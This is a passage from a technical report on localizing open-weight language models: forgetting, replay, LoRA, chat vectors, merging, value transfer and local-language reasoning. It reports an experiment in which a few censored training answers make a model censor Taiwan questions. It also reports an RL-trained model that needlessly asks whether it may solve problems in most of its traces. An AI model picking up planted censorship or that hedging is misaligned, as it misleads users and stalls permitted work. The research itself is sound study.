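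Replay also fails when a model has little capacity left. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per weight, until it could barely store more, and then taught it Spanish. No matter how strong they made the penalty, the model lost English as it learned Spanish. A model of the same size with less pretraining learned Spanish without losing English. Developers often train small open-weight models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, so a national project that picks the smallest version may find it the hardest to adapt. The Swallow results for Gemma 2 are consistent with this: the smallest version lost the most English, though the differences were slight.

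### Better code and mathematics data

Replay protects programming or mathematics skills only if the replayed text is good enough to exercise them. The Swallow team, for example, cut Llama 3.3's loss in programming from more than 20 points to 14 by having a language model rewrite the Python files in the training mix. Rewriting a large collection takes computing power, however, and every token of code replaces a token of local text.

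Adding code does not necessarily help more than adding other data. In the Swedish study, adding only code raised the average from 37.0 to 40.0, but so did adding only English or only general Swedish. The gain seems to have come from variety in the data, at least on tests that included no programming.

The evidence on mathematics comes mostly from fine-tuning. Typhoon 2's English arithmetic score roughly doubled after SCB 10X added mathematics and coding examples, but that gain reflects new practice as much as protection from forgetting. As Nemotron learned German, Thede and colleagues' replay method selected mathematics textbooks less often than their share of the available text, because the model was hardly forgetting them, and selected the most vulnerable kinds of web text up to 2.1 times as often. This hints that a developer who fills the replay data with textbook mathematics because the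 skill seems valuable may be protecting a skill that was in little danger.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the ways training can change a model by leaving far fewer weights to adjust. It freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix it adapts, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the large one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many.

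LoRA's reputation for reducing forgetting comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a model trained with LoRA scored 0.617 on tests of its older skills, compared with 0.545 after full training. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost the same, at 0.616 with LoRA and 0.613 with full training. The mathematics text was mainly English sentences, so there was less forgetting for LoRA to prevent.

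Reducing forgetting often means learning less of the new language. In Elhady and colleagues' Basque-only experiment, LoRA kept the in-context learning score at 39.6, about twice the score after full training. But the model answered only 28.0% of the Basque questions correctly, barely more than the 27.4% it answered before training. Full training with English replay reached 34.1%. Han and colleagues found a similarly poor tradeoff in Korean, where LoRA reduced forgetting by 12% but learning by 27%.

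Much of LoRA's protection against forgetting in that experiment came from keeping the output embeddings frozen, as it normally does. When Han and colleagues trained those weights too, forgetting increased 23-fold. A developer who adds new vocabulary has to train the output rows for the new entries, but would do well to keep the old rows frozen.

The Swedish study is more favourable. Borggren and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight Ministral on their best mix, once in full and once with LoRA.

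| | Newspaper tasks | General Swedish tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.6 | 58.7 |
| Full training | 44.1 | 45.9 |
| LoRA | 44.5 | 57.4 |

Training with LoRA worked at least as well as full training on the newspaper tasks and preserved nearly all of the model's general ability. Full training lost almost 13 points in Swedish, the language being trained, even though 30% of the training mix was replay. Ministral was already good at Swedish, so it only had to learn a style and some facts, and small adjustments may have been enough. Llama 2, by contrast, started with almost no Basque.

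LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full training, but not always. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, a model with 205 million weights learned less mathematics with LoRA than with full training and also forgot more. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on a simplified mathematical model of training. In that analysis, LoRA interferes less with the old task only until the network's units specialize in it. After that, LoRA reuses the specialized units, and the network forgets as much as it would under full training. It is unclear whether this applies to large language models, but it is a reason to measure forgetting after LoRA rather than assume the method has prevented it.

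### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning can teach a new task with less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers written by others, even if the model was very unlikely to produce them. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts, which it was already somewhat likely to produce.

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the model gives the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on examples that happen to use the second answer moves the model far from its original behavior. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the first, because the model gives that answer more often and is rewarded for it. Researchers measure the distance between models with KL divergence, which is zero when both give every answer the same probability. Computed one way, the divergence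 from the original model is ln(1/0.30), or about 1.2, for a model that always gives the first answer, and ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, for one that always gives the second.

*RL's Razor* (2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on new tasks and found consistently less forgetting with reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model had forgotten of its old tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). A developer could therefore use it to watch for forgetting without the original training data.

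In *RL's Razor*, supervised fine-tuning did just as well as reinforcement learning when its examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the advantage does not come from reinforcement learning as such. In a related approach, AI Singapore trained its latest models on their own responses.

Training on a model's own outputs cannot replace continued pretraining, because a model that never produces a correct sentence of Khmer has no correct examples to reinforce. The method also needs a reliable way to score outputs, which is easy to find for arithmetic but hard to find for prose quality. It also does not protect behaviour that the rewards don't measure, such as which language Evon answers in.

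## Do methods that restore lost skills also restore the foreign model's values?

Replay and LoRA protect a model's skills during training. Many developers also restore skills afterwards by copying them from a foreign assistant. One way is model merging, which combines the weights of two or more models without further training. Another is imitation, which trains the localized model on answers that another model wrote. Both are much cheaper than building an assistant from scratch, but both may copy the foreign assistant's judgments along with its skills. Restoring skills this way could therefore give a national model foreign defaults even if its developers never decided to limit its re-alignment.

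### Chat vectors

The simplest kind of merging uses a chat vector, the difference between a post-trained model and its pretrained-only version. The developer adds this difference to the localized model:

θ_new = θ_localized + (θ_assistant − θ_pretrained)

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights, and the part in brackets is the chat vector. A program subtracts and adds the weights position by position.

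Suppose a model has only three weights, and each affects one behavior. (In a real model, each weight affects many.) The first makes the model follow requests, the second helps it write Japanese, and the third keeps it neutral on moral questions such as duty to parents.

| | Requests | Japanese | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Foreign assistant | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
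| Chat vector | +0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Localized model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Localized model plus chat vector | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The resulting model follows requests as well as the foreign assistant does and keeps the Japanese it learned. It also takes on the assistant's neutrality, although the developer wanted only its ability to follow requests. The formula θ_assistant + (θ_localized − θ_pretrained) gives the same weights, so the finished model can also be seen as the foreign assistant with some Japanese training added.

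The arithmetic only works if a weight in a given position does the same job in all three models. Pretraining starts from random numbers, and a network's units can settle into any order, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the network's output. In an unrelated model, the first weight might handle Japanese and the second requests, so adding 0.8 to the first would ruin the model's Japanese. If the localized model and the assistant both started from the same pretrained weights, the positions still largely match.

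Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Chat Vector* using Llama 2, which is now several generations old. They trained the 13-billion-weight version on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and fine-tuned a copy on about 80,000 examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 80 questions in Chinese on a 10-point scale. The fine-tuned copy scored 6.13. The localized model scored 7.03 with Meta's chat vector instead of fine-tuning, and 7.37 with both.

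The chat vector also preserved the model's English. In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-weight version, the fine-tuned model scored 1.64 on the English questions, while the model with the chat vector scored 7.04, not far below the 7.91 of Meta's own assistant. The model with the chat vector also did slightly better in Chinese, scoring 6.58 against the fine-tuned model's 6.33.

A developer can also choose whose post-training to add. Huang and colleagues tried vectors from two other assistants built on Llama 2, and the scores in Chinese were 6.85 and 7.28. Any judgments in a chat vector come from whoever post-trained the assistant, which may be someone other than the base model's developer.

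### Refusals returned with the skills

Huang and colleagues also tested safety, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether a chat vector carries norms. They gave the models 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the answers were safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in the four categories where the models differed most.

| Model | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | Privacy |
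|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only Llama 2, localized and fine-tuned | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| The same, plus chat vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Localized without fine-tuning, plus chat vector | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Meta's assistant, localized and fine-tuned | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 |

Adding the vector cut unsafe answers to the insult prompts from 132 to 15 out of 200. The model in the second row answered these prompts entirely in Chinese, so safety behaviour from a mainly English model's post-training carried over into another language.

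The last row matters for the fourth link in the argument, that base-model defaults survive. Huang and colleagues also ran continued pretraining and fine-tuning on Meta's assistant. It gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the insult prompts, compared with 66.0% for the model that started from pretrained-only weights, so much of Meta's safety training survived localization without anyone restoring it. But their continued pretraining used only 3.1 billion tokens. The larger current projects use hundreds of billions, which might erase more.

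These norms are also uncontroversial. Hardly any government wants its national model to write insults or help with crimes, so the test cannot show whether contested judgments, such as a view on care homes, also transfer. The fine-tuned model in the first row had no safety training, so the vector supplied something it lacked. A vector might have much less effect on a model that had already learned the opposite judgment from thousands of local examples.

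The vector's effect also depends on its strength. When Huang and colleagues added it to Chinese-LLaMA, another localized model, only 20.9% of the answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, so the vector had brought in the assistant's preference for English. Halving the vector's strength raised that share to 99.9% but removed far more than half of its effect on safety. Unsafe answers to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%, and the general score fell from 7.07 to 4.61.

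That trade-off disappeared when the model had been fine-tuned first. With the half-strength vector, all of its answers were then in Chinese, and only 1.5% of its answers to the insult prompts were unsafe. A developer therefore cannot predict from a vector's strength how much of the assistant's behaviour it will bring in, and has to test the finished model to find out.

### Japanese models with borrowed reasoning

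Two Japanese companies, rinna and ABEJA, have used the method to turn localized versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 into reasoning models. The vector came from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model from the same family. According to Swallow LLM, rinna's model had 18 billion tokens of continued pretraining before the merge, and ABEJA's had 100 billion.

rinna's *QwQ Bakeneko 32B* (2025) gives the exact recipe. The company subtracted Qwen2.5-32B from QwQ-32B, multiplied the difference by 0.8, and added it to its own Japanese model, leaving out the embedding layer. It then did some preference tuning on 1,300 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another Chinese company. On Japanese MT-Bench, a dialogue test, the finished model scored 8.81 out of 10 for first replies, compared with 8.58 for QwQ. On a set of other Japanese tests it scored 78.3, compared with 76.1 for QwQ and 79.2 for rinna's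 model before the merge.

ABEJA started from Alibaba's finished assistant. *Qwen2.5-32B/7Bの日本語継続事前学習* (大谷, 服部 and colleagues, 2025) describes continued pretraining on mixed Japanese and English text, followed by a merge with a chat vector to improve instruction following. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.294 on Japanese MT-Bench. ABEJA then made a reasoning version by adding QwQ's chat vector and training the model further, according to the listing for *abeja/ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0* (2025). NEDO, the Japanese state agency that backed the project, reports a score of 8.669 for this version, against a target of 8.278.

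The first ABEJA model sometimes mixed Chinese into its Japanese answers. 大谷 and colleagues suspect that the chat vector or the original model's training data caused this. If the vector was responsible, this is another case of it adding unwanted behavior. A Japanese reader would notice stray Chinese characters much more easily than a slight lean in answers about family or politics.

Swallow LLM found no obvious weaknesses in either reasoning model. It calls chat vectors highly effective but says they only work within one model family. Making a full chat vector also requires the pretrained-only version of a model, which outsiders don't have for GPT-OSS.

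### Typhoon2-R1

The Thai company SCB 10X used a more elaborate merge. The company's 70-billion-parameter model, Typhoon 2, wrote good Thai but reasoned poorly. DeepSeek had distilled its larger R1 model into Meta's Llama 3.3 by training Llama on 800,000 examples, including 600,000 of R1's reasoning traces. The distilled model reasoned well, but only 19% of its answers to Thai prompts were in acceptable Thai. SCB 10X could merge the two models because both descend from the same pretrained Llama.

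Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, first used LoRA to fine-tune Typhoon on 24,000 examples. About 17,000 were English problems with R1's reasoning and answers. Another 6,500 had questions and answers translated into Thai, with the reasoning left in English, and the last 500 were R1's answers to general Thai prompts. They did this to bring the two models' internal representations closer together before the merge.

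The merge then took a weighted average of the changes each model had undergone since Llama 3.1:

θ_merged = θ_Llama + *w*(θ_DeepSeek − θ_Llama) + (1 − *w*)(θ_Typhoon − θ_Llama)

The method also drops a random part of the changes from the model with the smaller share and scales up the rest to compensate. SCB 10X set *w* to 0.75 from the first layer to layer 53, and then reduced it steadily to 0.125 at layer 80. The team expected early and middle layers to matter most for comprehension and abstract thinking, and late layers for fluent Thai. (Layer swapping, a related method, copies whole layers from one model into another.)

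In an early trial with *w* at 0.75 throughout, 59.8% of answers were in acceptable Thai. Giving Typhoon more weight in the late layers raised this to 87.6%, and better fine-tuning data raised it to 96.0%. The language average below covers instruction following and dialogue in Thai and English, plus the share of answers in acceptable Thai. The reasoning average covers mathematics and programming in both languages.

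| | Typhoon 2 | Typhoon2-R1 | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language average | 86.2 | 83.4 | 66.3 |
| Answers in acceptable Thai (%) | 98.8 | 96.0 | 19.0 |
| Reasoning average | 36.1 | 66.9 | 66.3 |
| Competition mathematics in Thai (%) | 3.3 | 46.6 | 40.0 |

The merged model lost 2.8 points in language. It scored half a point higher than DeepSeek's model in reasoning, but that difference is too small to be meaningful because the competition mathematics test has only 30 problems in each language. The overall average was 59.0 with fine-tuning alone, 63.9 with merging alone, and 76.5 with both. The fine-tuning cost about $120 in computing. The same method raised the overall average of AI Singapore's 70-billion-weight SEA-LION from 52.8 to 74.6.

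This is a very good trade-off for mathematics and Thai, but it is less clear whose defaults the model ended up with. DeepSeek's share of the merge averages about 64% across all layers. The change labelled "DeepSeek" also includes Meta's post-training, because SCB 10X measured it from the pretrained Llama, while DeepSeek had started from Meta's finished assistant. The merged model therefore combines post-training by an American, a Chinese and a Thai company. Pipatanakul and colleagues did not test its safety or its opinions, though they mention the lack of culturally aware reasoning traces as an unsolved problem.

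### Which of DeepSeek's refusals could the merge pass on?

DeepSeek-R1 is known for refusing questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, or answering them with set phrases that support the government's position. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored in one of these ways and that three other models did not treat as harmful. They then gave these prompts to the models DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

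The distilled Llama that went into Typhoon2-R1 censored 0.15% of the test prompts, or about 15. None of the other five distilled models censored more than 0.3%. All six had learned R1's reasoning from 800,000 examples but picked up hardly any of its political refusals, probably because few of those examples touched on the sensitive subjects. The merge therefore had very little of this behaviour to pass on. But the test counted only refusals and set phrases, and only in English, so it would have missed a long, reasoned answer that leaned towards Beijing's view.

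Naseh and colleagues then showed that a few censored answers in the training data could change this result. They fine-tuned Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 such answers, the model censored 82% of 200 new Taiwan questions, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When they replaced each of the 10 answers with the same fixed refusal, the rate was 98.5%.

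The model's skills hardly declined. With 30 censored answers in the training data, it solved 81.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% without them, and did slightly better on graduate-level science. But the censorship spread to other sensitive subjects, and the model more often answered ordinary science questions without reasoning first, because the censored examples contained no reasoning.

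Set phrases are probably easier to learn than a moral outlook, and a Chinese base model may have learned these particular phrases more readily than other models would. Still, the two experiments suggest that what a model learns by imitation depends heavily on which subjects the examples cover. The 500 general Thai prompts in SCB 10X's data therefore deserve attention despite their small number, because R1 itself answered them. The team removed answers that were not in Thai but does not mention checking for political content.

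### Answers written by Gemma and GPT-OSS

The Swallow team has used imitation on a much larger scale. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team took about 454,000 opening requests that people had typed to chatbots, translated them from English into Japanese, and had either Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3.1 write the answers. The localized model then learned to produce similar answers.

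The choice of teacher, the model that writes the training answers, makes a large difference to the trained model's score. On the 10-point Japanese dialogue test, an 8-billion-weight Swallow model scored 6.23 after training on Gemma's answers and 5.18 after training on Llama's, although the two teachers' own scores were only 0.32 points apart.

As with the later Swallow models, knowledge of Japan came mainly from continued pretraining, which Ma and colleagues found necessary for answering questions about Japanese history or social manners. A model built this way may know what Japanese etiquette requires but still give users much the same advice as Gemma about whether to follow it, though Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

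To train Llama 3.3 Swallow, the Swallow Project had Gemma generate six answers to each opening request and score them, then kept the best. Gemma also generated the follow-up requests and their answers, and the team discarded any follow-up answer that Gemma scored below 9 out of 10. If Gemma's answers tend to present caring for a parent as a personal choice, it would generate such answers and probably score them highly too. The finished assistant scored 0.772 on the dialogue test, almost the same as Gemma's 0.768. The Swallow Project concluded that it had inherited Gemma's dialogue capabilities, but nobody checked whether it had also inherited the opinions in Gemma's answers.

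The 2026 models use GPT-OSS as the teacher instead. Its reasoning traces and answers make up 15% of the continued-pretraining text, or about 31 billion tokens for each Qwen3 model and 63 billion for each GPT-OSS model. The team used them again in fine-tuning. It also trained its quality filter on the judgments of GPT-OSS Safeguard, so an OpenAI model influenced which Japanese web pages the new models learned from.

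These examples probably affect the two families' defaults differently. For GPT-OSS Swallow, the teacher and the base model are closely related, and Swallow LLM says it included the examples to preserve the original model's dialogue and reasoning. They work as replay, and may refresh OpenAI's defaults along with the model's skills. Qwen3 Swallow has a Chinese base model and an American teacher. Its answers on a contested subject might resemble Alibaba's, OpenAI's or neither, so a foreign default in the finished model might not come from the base model.

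Imitation probably transfers fewer refusals than a chat vector does. Ma and colleagues removed conversations flagged as toxic before collecting answers, so the teacher had fewer harmful requests to refuse. They acknowledge that some toxic content remains and leave safety to later work. A chat vector includes the changes from the assistant's safety training even if the developer has no examples of that training.

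Bhatia and colleagues' result on immigration is still the best evidence that ordinary answers can set a model's opinions, but it comes from outside localization. The claim that Swallow's opinions come from Gemma or GPT-OSS is only an inference.

### Testing whether judgments come along

For chat vectors, rinna's models are well suited to testing this because the company published its formula and all the models used in it are available. A tester could add QwQ's vector to the Japanese model at strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and measure how likely each version is to support, oppose or stay neutral on a list of contested questions. If the vector carries judgments, the answers should move towards QwQ's as the strength rises. If local text has lastingly changed the model's judgments, the answers should stop short of QwQ's even at full strength.

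Ma and colleagues have done half of the imitation experiment. They trained two copies of the same localized model on the same requests, one with Gemma's answers and the other with Llama's, but compared only the quality of the dialogue. Asking both copies and both teachers the same questions about values would show how much each copy takes on its teacher's values.

The order of the steps may matter as much as the choice of method. Suppose the developers of the three-weight model first train it on the family ministry's answers, which lowers the neutrality weight from 0.1 to −0.2. If they then add the chat vector, the weight rises by 0.3, back to 0.1. Real networks are more complicated, but Huang and colleagues' vector greatly changed a model's behavior when they added it after fine-tuning.

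Developers can avoid this problem by merging first and training on local values last. rinna already tunes on preferences after the merge, but it used 1,300 examples from DeepSeek-R1 to refine the model, not to teach it Japanese judgments.

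## What does it cost to make a model reason in the local language?

When SCB 10X prepared its Thai model for a merge with a reasoning model, it translated questions and answers into Thai but left the reasoning in English. Most open reasoning models likewise respond to a question in Thai by writing a long trace in English and then answering in Thai. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah, 2026) calls this English-pivoted reasoning, and uses native reasoning for a trace in the language of the question.

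### Why the trace is usually in English

Models learn to reason from worked examples. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most open datasets of these examples contain only English, and that many developers of large open-weight models don't disclose which languages they used. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to reason in English. If the model gets more answers right when it reasons in English, rewarding right answers also favours English, which may be what happened to Evon.

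Asking a model to reason in another language often fails. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason in French, but it almost always reasoned in English. When asked to reason in Japanese about Japanese mathematics questions, a smaller model distilled from R1 wrote about 80% of its reasoning in Chinese and 9% in Japanese. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the Greek developers Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) examined 1,000 reasoning traces from models by Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA and found none in Greek, even when the question was in Greek.

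### Why anyone would want a local trace

People can check a model's reasoning only if they can read it. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with school pupils, who learn little from a correct answer if the explanation is in English. Mofakhami and colleagues single out medicine as a field where readable reasoning matters. The invented family ministry might want to know whether a model considered the duty to parents before it answered, and any of its staff could check this if the trace were in the national language.

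English reasoning can also lose details of the question. In an example from *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model answering from German documents drops the umlaut of the river Südask when it reasons in English and keeps it when it reasons in German. Even so, forcing the model to reason in German did not beat its usual English reasoning in that study. A developer could translate the English trace for the user afterwards, which would make it readable but would not restore a detail the model had already lost.

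A readable trace may still be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by cutting traces short or inserting errors and checking whether the answers changed. Models relied on their traces more in other languages than in English, and larger models relied on them less. Traces in the local language are therefore probably somewhat useful for oversight, but less useful in the largest models.

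### Forcing the language with a prefix

Qi and colleagues wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning trace themselves, in the user's language. For a Thai user, it was roughly "By request, I will start thinking in Thai", written in Thai. A model predicts each token from those before it, so an opening in Thai makes more Thai likely.

They tried this on six models with 370 mathematics and science questions, each in 11 languages. The table shows percentages before and after adding the prefix.

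| Model | AIME traces in requested language | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | School arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
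| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

When made to reason in the local language, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored a third lower on AIME but no lower on school arithmetic. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell by half.

These averages cover every pairing of question language and requested thinking language, including a Thai question with reasoning requested in Russian. When the requested language matched the question's, the larger DeepSeek model did about two-thirds of its AIME reasoning in that language even without the prefix. The 8.5-point drop therefore doesn't exactly measure what a Thai user who wants Thai reasoning would lose.

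Zhao and colleagues used the same prefix technique on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages, and its effect on accuracy depended heavily on the model and the language. Compared with only asking the model to use the language, the prefix raised the average accuracy of a 70-billion-weight Llama distilled from R1 by about 3 points. But it lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 from 48% to 24% in Swahili and from 42% to 20% in Yoruba, both no better than guessing among four options.

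A prefix changes the language of the trace but gives the model no practice reasoning in that language, so Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 translated examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Nearly all of the Thai and Telugu traces and about 80% of the Japanese ones were then in the right language, but accuracy still fell. Accuracy recovered only slightly with 250 examples.

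### Ten billion tokens of practice

Lasbordes and colleagues suspected that such small amounts of training exaggerated the capability loss. They took about 500,000 English examples, mostly mathematics and code, and had Google's Gemma 3 translate them into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. Some were more than 30,000 tokens long, and on the longest ones Gemma often began to repeat itself. It also left out the reasoning in a small share of examples, regardless of length. The team therefore cut each example into pieces of about 2,000 tokens and translated each piece separately.

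For each language, they then fine-tuned two copies of the pretrained-only Qwen3-8B on about 10 billion tokens. For French, for example, both copies learned from the same French questions and answers, but one was trained on reasoning in French and the other on reasoning in English. The difference between their scores measures how much reasoning in French lowers performance, since both copies gained roughly the same knowledge from the questions and answers.

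Reasoning in the local language lowered the average score on five tests (school arithmetic, general knowledge, GPQA, AIME and programming) by 2.7 points in French, 3.1 in German, 1.9 in Spanish, 3.1 in Chinese and 3.5 in Swahili. Most of the loss came from AIME, where scores fell by 12 points in Swahili and 5 to 7 in the other four languages. Programming scores barely changed.

Lasbordes and colleagues call their range an upper bound because errors in the translated reasoning hurt only the native copy. That is plausible, but they trained far less than a commercial developer would, and more training might also help the English-pivoted copy.

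### Swapping in English middle layers

Layer swapping, which copies whole layers from one model into another, recovers some of the loss without further training. Lasbordes and colleagues also had a copy of Qwen trained entirely on the English examples. They put layers 13 to 22 of that copy, out of 36 numbered from 0, into each native model:

θ_swapped = θ_English in layers 13 to 22, and θ_native in all other layers

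They chose these layers by comparing how fine-tuning had changed the weights for each of the six languages. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity was about 0.6 in the middle layers and much lower at both ends. This suggests that the middle layers do much the same work in every language, while the outer layers handle the language itself. When the team swapped in English layers beyond the 22nd, the French model began to reason in English. For Chinese, they had to stop earlier, at layer 20.

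| | French | German | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests, native reasoning | 72.4 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 67.0 |
| Five tests, after the swap | 74.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| Five tests, English-pivoted | 75.0 | 75.7 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| AIME, native reasoning | 55.7 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 47.7 |
| AIME, after the swap | 59.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 50.3 |
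| AIME, English-pivoted | 62.8 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 59.7 |

The swapped models still wrote nearly all their traces in the local language. On average, the swap closed 89% of the gap in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese, and the Spanish model slightly outperformed its English-pivoted counterpart.

The averages overstate how well the method works on hard problems. On AIME, the swap closed only about half of the gap in the three European languages and about a quarter in Chinese and Swahili. The averages are higher because the swapped models often outperformed their English-pivoted counterparts in school arithmetic and programming. The swap may close the gap entirely for a tutor that helps children with fractions, but it would close only part of it for a model used by engineers.

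The benefit also depends on taking the middle layers from the English model. When they came from the German or Chinese model instead, the French model's improvement disappeared. One possible reason is that Qwen's middle layers already represent text in a way closer to English, so English examples train them more effectively.

### Japanese traces by reinforcement learning

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026), of the Japanese company CyberAgent, tried to get the finished 8-billion-weight Qwen3 Swallow to produce reasoning traces in Japanese. Jinnai first fine-tuned the model briefly on mathematics and programming traces that gpt-oss-120b had translated into Japanese, then applied two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round gave separate credit for the right format, for reasoning in Japanese and for a correct answer. The stricter second round required both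 precise formatting and a correct answer.

The generous first round mattered because GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning used here, compares several attempts at the same question, and the model learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. That happened in an average of 58% of batches without the brief fine-tuning, and in fewer than 7% with it.

On eight tests, every reasoning trace from the finished model contained at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese script, even when the question was in English. On Japanese science questions, the figure was 73% for Swallow and 34% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A trace could meet this measure just by quoting a word from the question, but Jinnai reports that the finished model's traces were entirely in Japanese.

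The same fine-tuning and first round failed on Qwen3-8B. After 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 6 of 192 traces (3.1%) contained Japanese, and the count was the same after 15,000 steps. These few traces appeared only when the task itself asked for Japanese output. On other questions the chance was close to zero, so the reward had almost no Japanese traces to reinforce. If every attempt had a 3% chance of being in Japanese, 22% of groups of eight would include at least one such trace (1 − 0.97⁸).

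The language reward may work without Japanese continued pretraining, though Jinnai concludes that the pretraining is necessary. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning in the target language only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial reasoning traces already used it. Alibaba's pretrained-only Qwen3 models met this condition in all the languages tested, while most of its post-trained ones met it only in Chinese. Qwen3-8B is post-trained, so perhaps it knew enough Japanese to reason in it but had learned to reason only in English.

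More fine-tuning might also have been enough. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA, without continued pretraining, to fine-tune four already post-trained models on 118,092 mostly Greek examples, about half of which included reasoning traces. Afterward, about 98% of the models' reasoning traces were in the same language as the question. When they later trained one of the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy and format, its Greek reasoning survived, unlike Evon's Indian-language answers.

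Jinnai's model was competitive with Swallow and Qwen3-8B on most English tests but less accurate on cultural tests and on science and mathematics questions in Japanese. Most of its training questions were in English, which may explain this odd pattern. Jinnai also capped answers at 4,096 tokens, a quarter of what Dobler and colleagues allowed, so the limit may have cut off some reasoning traces.

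In 84.8% of the traces, the model's reasoning opened with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The reward depended on the language of the trace and the final answer, and apparently nothing discouraged this unnecessary opening.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about method. Mofakhami and colleagues tested both a prefix and training, though on different models. The prefix cut the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B outside English from 39.8% to 27.6% on PolyMath, a test that goes up to competition mathematics, and from 79.9 to 67.7 on open-ended writing. They also trained Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, to reason in 45 languages, and trained a second copy on the same data with English reasoning traces. Outside English, the version trained to reason in 45 languages scored at most 3 points lower than the copy on five of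 six tests, and lost nothing on writing.

On PolyMath, however, Qwen's score fell by two-fifths, from 18.6% to 11.1%, when it was forced to reason in the local language. It still solved more than twice as many of these problems as the multilingual Tiny Aya. A government that needs a model to do hard mathematics in the local language may do better by adding a crude prefix to a strong base model than by carefully training a weaker one.

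The amount of local-language data matters too. Lasbordes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Barua and colleagues on the same pretrained-only Qwen3-8B. In that experiment, native-language reasoning lowered the score on AIME in French by about 17 points. Datasets at that time had at most a few thousand traces per language. With several hundred thousand traces, Lasbordes and colleagues measured a drop of 7 points.

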